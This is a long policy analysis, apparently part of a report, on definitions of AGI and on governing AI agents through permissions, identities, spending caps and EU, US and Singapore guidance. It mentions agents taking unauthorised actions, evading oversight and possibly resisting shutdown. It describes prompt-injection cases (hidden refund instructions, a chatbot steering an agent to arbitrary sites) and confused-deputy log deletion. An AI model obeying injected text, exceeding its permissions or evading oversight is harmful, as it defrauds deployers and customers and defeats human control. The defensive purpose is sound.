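Live Science reports criticism that rival developers can't use the adapter, which is a good reason to compare models on the Standard score. But the adapter score is more informative for a regulator who wants to know what a determined user can do with a model, because real users will also look for a better harness. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it gave the model hints about the puzzles.

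ARC Prize declined to treat a near-perfect score on its benchmark as proof of AGI because the benchmark's environments are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had described the benchmark as a way to detect AGI when top models scored below 1%. The two positions are compatible if failing puzzles that people can solve reveals a gap in a system's abilities, but passing them doesn't rule out gaps the puzzles don't test.

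Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised a related objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called Astra impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic models of each game, but said the key unknown was how robust that ability is outside the benchmark. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A few days later he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

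Astra's classification under the EU rules is much easier to establish. Huang said OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for such hardware, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Could it trigger legal duties? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GPAI model | Yes | It already does |
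| EU: GPAI model with systemic risk | Almost certainly, on training compute | It already does |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown; OpenAI's launch announcement gave no GDPval score | Not without an agreed list of work and a test of autonomy |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least "emerging"; higher levels not shown | Only with an agreed set of tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not shown; ARC-AGI-3 mainly concerns one of the ten abilities | In form, yes, because it produces a score |
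| Forecasting Research Institute | Not shown; one weak occupation would rule it out | Hardly, as someone would have to test every occupation |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | No, because nobody can test "any skill" |
| US executive order on "SI" | Yes, as does a spam filter | No; it only governs agencies' wording |

OpenAI did publish one result closer to office work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. That is clear progress towards the Charter's standard, but the test covers one kind of skill and doesn't compare the model with the people who do the work.

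### Whether AGI can guide policy

Everyone in the dispute over Astra accepted the same scores and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues had described this problem a year earlier in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Their argument is about research, but much of it also applies to policy. A shared word creates an illusion of consensus, so people can agree to "prepare for AGI" while preparing for different things. Choosing which abilities count also involves values, which a technical-sounding term hides. "Economically valuable work", for example, leaves out most unpaid care. They recommend that researchers state specific goals and involve more people in choosing them.

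Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that for years the term fairly consistently meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say others then weakened it, first to broad success on benchmarks and then to the ability to do a large share of paid work, while commercial incentives to claim success grew. If they are right, the solution is to return to the old standard. But that standard doesn't specify how to measure robustness or flexibility, so a regulator would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

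One reply is that a vague term can be made usable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AGI lacks a concrete definition and propose a score to measure it. Private parties can also agree on who will apply the term. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Laws, too, often start with a vague phrase and add a workable test. "High-impact capabilities" is no clearer than AGI, but the EU made it usable by adding a numerical threshold and a power to designate models.

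That reply answers the charge of vagueness, but AGI would still make a poor trigger for duties. All five definitions of AGI, including ARC Prize's, require breadth, but a model may be able to cause serious harm without it. A model that was superb at breaking into computer networks but had no lasting memory would lose ten points under *A Definition of AGI* and might not qualify, yet it would still be dangerous. A duty that began only at AGI would begin too late for such a model. The concept is more useful for long-range planning, where a government may reasonably want to consider what would happen to employment or tax revenue if machines could do most jobs, without having to say when that would happen.

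### What rules can measure instead

Legislators have mostly used proxies for dangerous capability, most commonly training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10^26. According to Landes, bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems above 10^25 until a federal review process is running. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and neither the developer nor the model can lower it by underperforming on a test.

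The amount of compute used in training is a poor measure of how well a developer used it. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. It also doesn't account for changes made after training. Astra gained more than 35 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, with no additional training. If 100,000 chips can reach the EU's threshold in little more than a day, the threshold will also soon cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier, unless the Commission uses its power to adjust it.

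Measured capability is closer to what legislators care about. The American order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework based on such measurements. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and developers in the framework can ask in advance about a model they are still working on. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to pass or fail it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it measures the right thing.

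The Astra results show that a law based on a benchmark score would need to name the harness, the reasoning effort and the version of the test. If a law had set its threshold at 50% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra with the Standard harness would have fallen below it at medium reasoning effort (38.6%) and above it at high effort (54.8%). With the adapter, it would have passed easily at both. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Once several models score near 100% on a benchmark, regulators can also no longer use it to distinguish between them.

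A revenue threshold is easy to audit and spares small firms the cost of compliance. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, revenue reflects a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its model. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no product yet would fall below the threshold, as would many university or government laboratories. SB 53 also applies the compute threshold, which reduces the opposite error of burdening a large company that has only a modest model.

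Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII count a model's users, which shows how many people a fault could affect. The count is a poor measure for models whose parameters anyone can download, because people who download them don't have to register. It also doesn't cover events before release, including the unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

The measures are useful at different times. Regulators can use compute to identify models for closer attention before they are built, then use capability tests to establish which of them are dangerous. Revenue can help regulators decide how much paperwork to require of a developer, and user numbers become relevant after release. Even together, the measures would leave gaps. A small company could train a compact model on the outputs of a much larger one and stay under the limits for compute, revenue and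 users. Regulators would learn what the compact model could do only if someone tested it.

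## Do agents need rules of their own?

Thresholds for compute, capability and revenue help to decide which developers owe special duties. Deployers are a separate matter. The authorities that have written guidance for them on agents seldom set out the whole argument for doing so, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Guidance for generative AI relies on a person who checks the output before it has any effect.
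2. An agent's actions take effect without that check.
3. Other law, on automated decisions, security and products, does not make up for the missing check.
4. So agents need guidance in addition to the existing rules.

A few extra principles, like the two that Canada added to FASTER, would satisfy the conclusion. It doesn't call for a new statute, which is often what people who dispute it are arguing against.

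### The missing check

In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works and concluded that agents warrant targeted governance. But they class only one of the 21 as empirical. Most of the others are conceptual or legal, so they explain why agents might cause a different kind of harm but provide little evidence of how often that happens.

Canada's guide for public servants does rely almost throughout on a reader to correct the output. Legislation on generative AI relies on one much less. Since August 2023 China has required a security assessment before a company releases a generative AI service to the public, and since September 2025 it has required labels on generated content, both visible and hidden in the file's metadata. Neither rule depends on anyone correcting the output. The claim that the rules rely on a human check is therefore sound for workplace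 guidance but overstated for the regulation of generative AI as a whole. Labels don't help much with agents, though, because a label on a payment protects nobody once the money has left the account.

Some agents have acted unchecked. The Australian gym assistant removed another customer from a waiting list before anyone could object. In the United States, FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes lawmakers' alarm at reports that outside agents had taken unauthorised actions in consumers' bank accounts. But a harness can hold every action for approval, and most agents in the British survey of financial firms still supported decisions that people made. If agents act unchecked only when someone has turned off the approval step, the obvious remedy is to leave it on.

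*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in financial services in which a firm introduces an agent to support decisions, then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system but only the controls of a cautious pilot project, without anyone having decided that it should. Joshi and colleagues take this pattern from an earlier account and don't count how often it happens. It is still plausible, because every confirmation takes time and each relaxation looks small. Guidance written for a drafting tool also gives the firm no obvious point at which to reconsider.

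So an agent lacks the check only for the actions its deployer no longer approves individually, which is another reason to tie guidance to permissions.

### How the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU is a hard test for the claim that other law leaves a gap, because it has a general statute on AI. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that an agent meets every part of this definition. The Act never defines "agent", and they think the legislature left the term out deliberately so that it wouldn't have to revise the definition for each new architecture.

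When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, and the agent's builder has duties under the rules for AI systems. According to the European Commission, the rules for systems include bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may oblige the builder to design in safeguards. They also include transparency requirements, which have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. High-risk agents must meet further requirements from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category.

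Whether an agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues examine common types of agent, most of which have the same basic design: a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment. One that answers customers and issues refunds is usually subject only to the Act's transparency duties, though data protection law also applies.

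The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make it harder to avoid the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission would assess several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would do the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The definitions of agentic AI left in doubt the case of a benefits claim decided by a chain of narrow tools. Under the draft guidelines, an agency could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that each tool does only a small part of the job. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't help either, since human involvement doesn't change what a system is for.

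This largely supports the Commission's position that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents. But the Act can require little of an agent it covers. A personal assistant that books gym classes has no purpose on the high-risk list, so the Act mainly requires transparency, and telling a customer who lost her place in the queue that an AI was responsible would not restore it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited tenders for work on evaluating their safety and security.

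### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change after its provider has shown that it complies. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers chose to interview. After six months it ranks people with career breaks lower than before, although nobody has changed its code. Under Article 3(23), a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A high-risk system then normally needs a new assessment. It is hard to say whether, or when, the change in the recruitment agent's rankings became a substantial modification.

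Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This seems to me an argument against new law, though people sometimes use it to argue for one.

The Act applies to the drifting recruitment agent, and the agent does not comply with it. Builders lack sufficient instructions on how to comply, including how much an agent may remember, which changes to record and when to test again. In April 2026, most of the technical standards that should supply this detail were still confidential working drafts, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The standards can be finished and the guidance published without amending the Act.

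### What the 1.9 and the 1.0 measure

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, try to put numbers on the gap. Their book, released as a preprint in October, divides an AI system into eight layers and scores how far six regimes reach each one. The regimes are the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's AI rules, American federal and state law, NIST's voluntary risk framework and an international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

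- 0: no provision reaches the layer.
- 1: provisions reach it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance.
- 2: a general duty reaches it.
- 3: a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

| Layer | Group | EU AI Act | Average of the six regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Classical | 3 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval | Classical | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model | Classical | 3 | 2.3 |
| Output | Classical | 2 | 1.7 |
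| Memory | Agentic | 1 | 1.0 |
| Agent (delegation and authority to act) | Agentic | 0 | 0.3 |
| Action | Agentic | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback | Agentic | 2 | 1.7 |

The four classical layers average 1.9 and the four agentic layers 1.0. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that the scores are their own reading of the legal texts and that anyone who disagrees can change them and recalculate. Some scores are open to dispute. For example, Darapaneni and colleagues give the AI Act 1 for action, citing its requirement for a way to stop a high-risk system and its duties on deployers. Those look more like general duties, and a 2 would raise the Act's agentic average from 1.0 to 1.25.

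The scale favours specific rules, because a general duty that worked perfectly would score only 2, so a technology-neutral law can never get the top score. The averages also give a voluntary framework the same weight as a binding statute. The six regimes leave out most industry-specific law, although the book predicts that finance will have the fullest column of any sector because financial regulators already govern the decision.

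The score of 0.3 for the agent layer is harder to explain away. Darapaneni and colleagues found no instrument that defines delegation or the handover of a task between agents. They imagine an Indian clinic where a diagnostic agent is allowed to order confirmatory tests. The agent reads a note that the patient declines further testing but books the test anyway, because it kept no record of where its instruction came from. They say the product could comply with every applicable regime, none of which would have prevented or recorded the error. The patient could presumably still complain under ordinary medical law, but only after the error, and without a record she might struggle to show what went wrong.

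### American bank supervisors and SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their guidance on model risk. This is the risk that a bank loses money because a quantitative model, such as one that estimates whether borrowers will default, is wrong or misused. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), does not cover generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in footnote 3. In the same footnote they tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to guide the controls for anything the guidance excludes.

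Lawyers and journalists interpreted the exclusion in different ways. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor welcomed it, saying that it ended uncertainty and would help banks innovate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that it left bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell does not read it as an exemption, because banks' general obligations to manage risk still apply.

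The text supports Sullivan & Cromwell's view. SR 26-2 doesn't bind banks even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they still can for unsafe or unsound practices. The exclusion therefore removed no enforceable duty, but it did leave banks without a shared method for agents. For a conventional model, the guidance describes validating it before use, monitoring it and comparing its outputs with what later happened. This suits a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually learns whether borrowers repaid. But an agent that answers customers, changes records and moves money produces no single estimate to compare with later events.

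The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Sources told Reuters in June that supervisors were meanwhile relying on existing frameworks for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October supervisors were asking more pointed questions about what limits banks place on agents, who approves and audits the agents' actions, and how a bank would shut one down.

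On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners. It covers the systems that SR 26-2 had left out, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out. The framework creates no new requirements and no separate category of AI risk. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors that examiners may weigh, including whether an action is reversible, how autonomous the system is and what permissions it has. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

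These supervisors already had broad powers over anything a bank does, yet within seven months one of them decided that its examiners needed specific questions about agents. That decision is decent evidence for added guidance, and also evidence that a regulator can add it without new law.

### The case for technology-neutral rules

A technology-neutral rule regulates a decision or a result, whatever produces it. Supporters argue first that such rules date more slowly than rules for particular technologies. Since 2022, China has issued separate provisions for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, but Darapaneni and colleagues found none yet for agents. Under this approach, each new kind of system leaves a gap until officials write another rule. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act avoids this problem because it requires lenders to give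 specific reasons for refusing credit, whoever or whatever made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars in 2022 and 2023 applying this requirement to complex models and withdrew them in 2025, but the duty in the statute did not change.

Legislators have already dealt with many automated decisions besides credit. EU financial law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls and test their systems. Nannini and colleagues map eight other EU instruments that can apply alongside the AI Act, depending on what an agent does. A coding agent that contributes to a connected product may trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, and nearly any agent that handles customer records triggers data protection law. A law specifically for agents would be one more that a small company has to reconcile with the rest.

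Vendors can also evade rules that depend on a definition of an agent. If duties apply only to software that acts without approval, a vendor can add an approval button that staff press without reading what they approve. If duties apply only to software that plans over several steps, the vendor can split the agent into narrow tools. The Commission's draft answer is to consider the tools' combined purpose and disregard the human reviewer, an approach that is itself technology-neutral.

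These are good reasons to keep "agent" out of statutes, but weaker reasons not to issue guidance. General duties work best where a legislature has already considered the decision, and agents are also used where it hasn't. Financial law governs a firm's own trading algorithm, but Darapaneni and colleagues found nothing in it on a firm delegating trading authority to an agent that then calls other agents. Lawyers answer for every citation they file, yet no bar council has said whether a lawyer may leave the filing itself to an agent. Without guidance, courts will have to settle these questions when disputes arise.

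It is also less of a problem if guidance goes out of date, because its publisher can revise it, as Singapore did within about four months. And guidance doesn't have to depend on a definition. Nannini and colleagues advise builders to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and to worry less about how to classify its architecture. This advice applies even if a vendor calls the product an assistant.

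### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge special treatment more broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but which they still consider normal technologies. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

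Their reasoning depends on how inventions spread. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates new methods, the products built on them, early adoption and the slower adaptation that follows. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A hospital that buys a very good diagnostic model, for example, still has to change its records, staffing and procedures. If every stage takes time, institutions have time to respond, and the date "AGI" arrives is a poor guide to when the economy will change.

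*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a leading goal, with resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Aalborg University explains to Danish students on one of its courses that Denmark can mostly adapt existing regulation if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional.

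The essay's argument isn't a reason to oppose guidance on agents. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the argument doesn't extend to laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes. A wrongly closed service request is also a present harm. Resilience also resembles Canada's principle of recoverability, since both assume that some failures won't be prevented.

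Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In the subtitles of two essays listed in their *At a glance*, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts (*AGI is not a milestone*, May 2025) and urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance" (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, May 2026). In August 2026 they published early evidence, from two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are not many, and the finding may date quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned new supporters against joining them merely because GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same logic, an impressive release such as GPT-6 Astra doesn't refute them.

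One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on keeping AI's goals in line with people's. The remark about popularity may be right, but it doesn't answer the essay's argument. A better objection is to the claim that adoption must be slow. People had to do the adapting for past technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work itself. Other sceptics of AGI start from society rather than from the pace of adoption. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it like the alchemists' philosopher's stone, a substance that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind.

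### From agents to AGI

The argument about a missing check doesn't apply directly to AGI, because a very general system could still submit every action for approval. Few people who worry about AGI would find that reassuring, but they have to argue from different premises, about the scale at which such systems would work and whether people could keep control of them.

Of the two, scale is closer to the argument about agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from single-digit thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software. If a company with 5,000 employees ran 200,000 AI researchers, each employee would have to supervise 40 of them, who would work through the night. Employees could still have to approve actions,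 but could not give the approvals much attention. This is a larger version of the problem with agents, and some of the same remedies apply, such as tighter permissions and fewer actions that need judgement.

Loss of control is a different kind of problem. Guidance for deployers assumes that somebody can withdraw an agent's access, stop it and repair the damage, but the fear about AGI is that a system might get around those measures. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because Nannini and colleagues already list evasion of oversight, which may result from how developers train models, among the compliance problems of ordinary agents. But when an agent books the wrong flight, people can still correct the mistake and write a better rule. They might be unable to do so if they lost control of a far more capable system.

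The case for special rules on AGI therefore depends much more on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their opponents can answer that the risk could still be large even if the estimates are unreliable, and that waiting for better evidence is risky if the first failure could be irreversible. More testing and fuller reporting of incidents would reduce the uncertainty, so both sides have reason to want them. Most of that work would fall to developers and governments, because a gym or a benefits office can't test whether a model would resist being shut down.

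## Limits on what an agent may do

A deployer decides which accounts, tools and data an agent can use, though it has no say in how the developer trained the model. Bounded autonomy, one of the two principles Canada added for agents, concerns the deployer's decisions. The Government of Canada calls it a preventive control because it makes unsafe actions less likely. Each agent should run at a labelled permission level, such as "read only" or "draft only", and show its users a short, plain list of what it can and cannot do.

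Singapore's IMDA also starts with limits. Version 1.5 of its framework, revised after feedback from more than 60 companies, has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end users to act responsibly. This order is sensible because people can test and supervise an agent much more easily once someone has decided what it can do.

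### Setting the limits

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle complaints about late deliveries. The advice from Singapore, Canada and the six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* overlaps enough to make a single procedure:

1. Choose a narrow task. "Handle late-delivery complaints" is narrow, while "look after our customers" is not. The Government of Canada suggests trying decision support and low-risk internal work first. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners add that an organisation might do better to drop a low-value process than to automate it.
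2. List the action space. For each tool, the retailer writes down which systems it reaches, whether it can change them and whether anyone can reverse the change.
3. Start read-only. At first the agent looks up orders and drafts replies, and staff do the rest.
4. Grant write access for one step at a time. The agent may issue a refund once it has matched a complaint to an order, but it still can't edit the order.
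5. Cap amounts and rates, for instance the size of a refund and the number of refunds per hour.
6. Fix the procedure. The agent checks the order, the delivery date and any earlier refund, in that order, before it pays.

Adding powers one by one follows an old rule of computer security called least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has up-to-date software documentation. The six agencies give examples of agents with more access than they need, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

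Telling an agent in its prompt not to use a tool doesn't prevent it from doing so. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of it. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block the agent from calling the tool. It also considers a sequence of steps built into the software more robust than an instruction to follow that sequence.

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype of such a control. A separate program intercepts every tool call and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. The program checks these against a set of rules and allows or blocks the call. It also blocks the call if no rule applies or if part of the program fails. The model has no part in the decision. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit the control. However, the prototype only simulated verifying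 credentials, and the team had not yet connected it to agent software in commercial use.

These checks fit naturally in the harness or the software next to it. In September 2026, ASD released guidance on agentic AI harnesses and how they affect security, governance and operational risk.

The six agencies want organisations to check permissions at every call, and they describe a scenario in which an organisation checks them only once, at start-up. A support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which received broad access on the first day. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on the old authorisation, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

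Even a careful list of tools can miss something. In the Government of Canada's model version of its ticketing case, the agent cannot change a ticket's status, but its drafts still trigger closures. The team recovers because it had also set the agent to pause on any attempted closure.

### The refund agent's largest loss

Suppose the retailer lets its agent pay refunds of up to $50 each, at most 100 times an hour. If the agent goes wrong, through error or attack, the most it can pay out is

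largest loss = cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until it stops

Over two hours that is $50 × 100 × 2 = $10,000. If someone stops the agent after ten minutes, it is $50 × 100 × 1/6, or about $833.

The second figure assumes that the harness spaces the payments evenly, one every 36 seconds. Some limits of 100 an hour instead reset the count at the start of each hour. An agent under such a limit could make 100 payments just before ten o'clock and 100 more just after, and lose the full $10,000 within a couple of minutes.

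| Change | Term it reduces | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None; staff notice after two hours | | $10,000 |
| Cap of $20 per refund | Cap | $4,000 |
| 25 refunds an hour | Rate | $2,500 |
| Staff stop the agent after ten minutes | Time | $833 |
| Budget of $1,000 a day | The total | $1,000 |
| No access to other customers' files | None | $10,000 |
| Staff review every refusal | None | $10,000 |

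Unlike the other changes, the daily budget works even if nobody notices the problem. At full speed the agent would spend $1,000 in 12 minutes and then have to stop. According to IMDA, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a similar ceiling for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

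A retailer could add a limit per customer, since someone who can't get a $500 refund may ask for ten refunds of $50.

The formula covers only money that leaves the retailer's account. It doesn't cover a leak of customer addresses, which can happen in a single message and can't be undone by stopping the agent a minute later. Restricting which files the agent can read and where it can send data helps prevent such leaks. A wrongful refusal costs the retailer nothing, so by the formula an agent that refused every refund would be perfectly safe. The customer bears that loss, as in the Australian gym case, so a deployer that relies only on the formula will set limits that protect itself and not its customers. A tighter cap might even make refusals more common, if the agent rejects a $60 claim that it should pass to a colleague.

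### Prompt injection

A perfectly obedient agent would still need limits, because it might obey the wrong person. The harness passes everything to the model as one long text, so the model has to work out which parts are instructions. For example, a complaint might include a claim, in white type that a person wouldn't notice, that the retailer has approved refunds to six other accounts.

The Government of Canada tells departments to treat outside text as data to analyse, not as instructions to follow. That is the right aim, but if the rule exists only in the prompt, the model still has to apply it, and prompt injections are designed to stop the model from doing so. The six agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions, but call input controls a partial remedy.

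In a trial that IMDA describes, Google and three Singapore government bodies tested computer-use agents. One task was to test the safety of other companies' chatbots, which required the agent to read their replies. The testers examined what happened when a malicious chatbot hid instructions in its answers. In some instances the agent followed them and went to arbitrary web addresses. IMDA doesn't say how often this happened, so the result shows only that the attack can work. One remedy IMDA suggests is a list of permitted websites, which doesn't require the model to recognise the attack.

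The law firm Mallesons warns in particular about systems that combine sensitive data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A malicious email can trick an agent with all three into sending company information to an outsider. Removing any one of the three prevents this. The refund agent has to read complaints, which are untrusted content, and it needs some customer data to find an order. The retailer can most easily restrict communication, for example by letting the agent reply only to the address on the customer's account.

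These limits don't prevent injection, but they bound the loss it can cause. An attacker who fools the refund agent can still collect $50 refunds until the budget runs out or someone steps in, but can't use the agent to empty the bank account. Fraud losses of this kind are a familiar problem for retailers.

### An identity for each agent

The payment system applies limits to accounts, so an agent's limit depends on whose account it uses. The quickest way to get an agent working is often to let it log in as an employee. If a supervisor who can refund up to $5,000 lends the agent her password, the payment system will accept refunds of up to $5,000 from the agent, and the $50 cap will exist only in the prompt. The system also can't count the agent's refunds separately from hers or block the agent without blocking her.

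Agents that share a key cause similar problems. The six agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. An attacker can then pass as a trusted agent, and the records of their actions will look legitimate.

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The identity should point to whoever is accountable for the agent: a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record the capacity in which the agent is acting, because an agent that books a room on its own initiative may have different permissions from one that books it for the finance director. A central catalogue holds the identities and their permissions, so that someone can find and remove those no longer in use. The six agencies would refuse access to any agent or key that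 isn't in the register.

Even if an agent has a separate identity, a person with few rights may persuade it to use its broader rights on their behalf. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates on company devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

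IMDA's rule of thumb is that a user can't give an agent more authority than the user has. For a request from a particular person, the agent's authority is then the overlap between two sets:

authority for the task = what the agent may do ∩ what the user may do

When an agent works for an insider who has no right to delete firewall logs, the agent has no right to delete them either. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal agent for breaches of this kind. Knovel tried all 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business domains to see whether any user could obtain information outside their rights.

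The overlap should shrink further when an agent delegates. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to find out when a parcel arrived, the sub-agent needs access to one delivery record for a few minutes, but not the customer's payment history or the power to pay. The six agencies say that extra rights should end as soon as the sub-task does. An agent should not change its own privileges, and any delegation without prior approval should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

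Even so, a rule that no sub-agent may do more than its parent isn't enough to limit losses. If the refund agent creates five sub-agents and each gets a copy of its limits, none of them has more authority than the parent, but together they can pay out $50,000 in two hours. The sub-agents need to draw on one shared allowance.

IMDA acknowledges that ordinary identity systems usually rely on fixed permissions and a single individual, and that they have difficulty with an agent that serves several people or creates sub-agents. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that standards specific to agents are still being written. NIST's design tenets for agent identity followed in October. For now, a deployer has to piece together the rules for delegation from guidance and whatever its suppliers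 offer.

### Harm from agents that keep to their limits

Suppose the retailer now has two agents. One can update customers' contact and bank details but can't pay anyone. The other can pay refunds to the bank account on file but can't change it. An attacker poses as a customer, asks the first agent to record a new account number and then complains to the second about a late parcel. The second agent pays the attacker a refund, although both agents have stayed within their permissions.

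Least privilege helped create this gap, because splitting the work between two agents gave each a short list of powers. The dangerous combination that Mallesons describes can also be spread across several agents, if one reads outside messages, another holds confidential files and a third sends email. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which engineers map every route untrusted data can take through the system. Here the map would show that an outsider's message can reach the field that determines where refunds go.

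Rules that check one action at a time would allow both steps. Joshi and colleagues' system can do a little better because it can attach a duty to a permission. In their example, an agent may install software only if it then notifies the chief information security officer. The retailer could require any agent that changes bank details to place a hold on refunds to that customer. But the system leaves the agent to carry out the duty, and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. For a refund that takes seconds, it would be safer to have the customer database place the hold.

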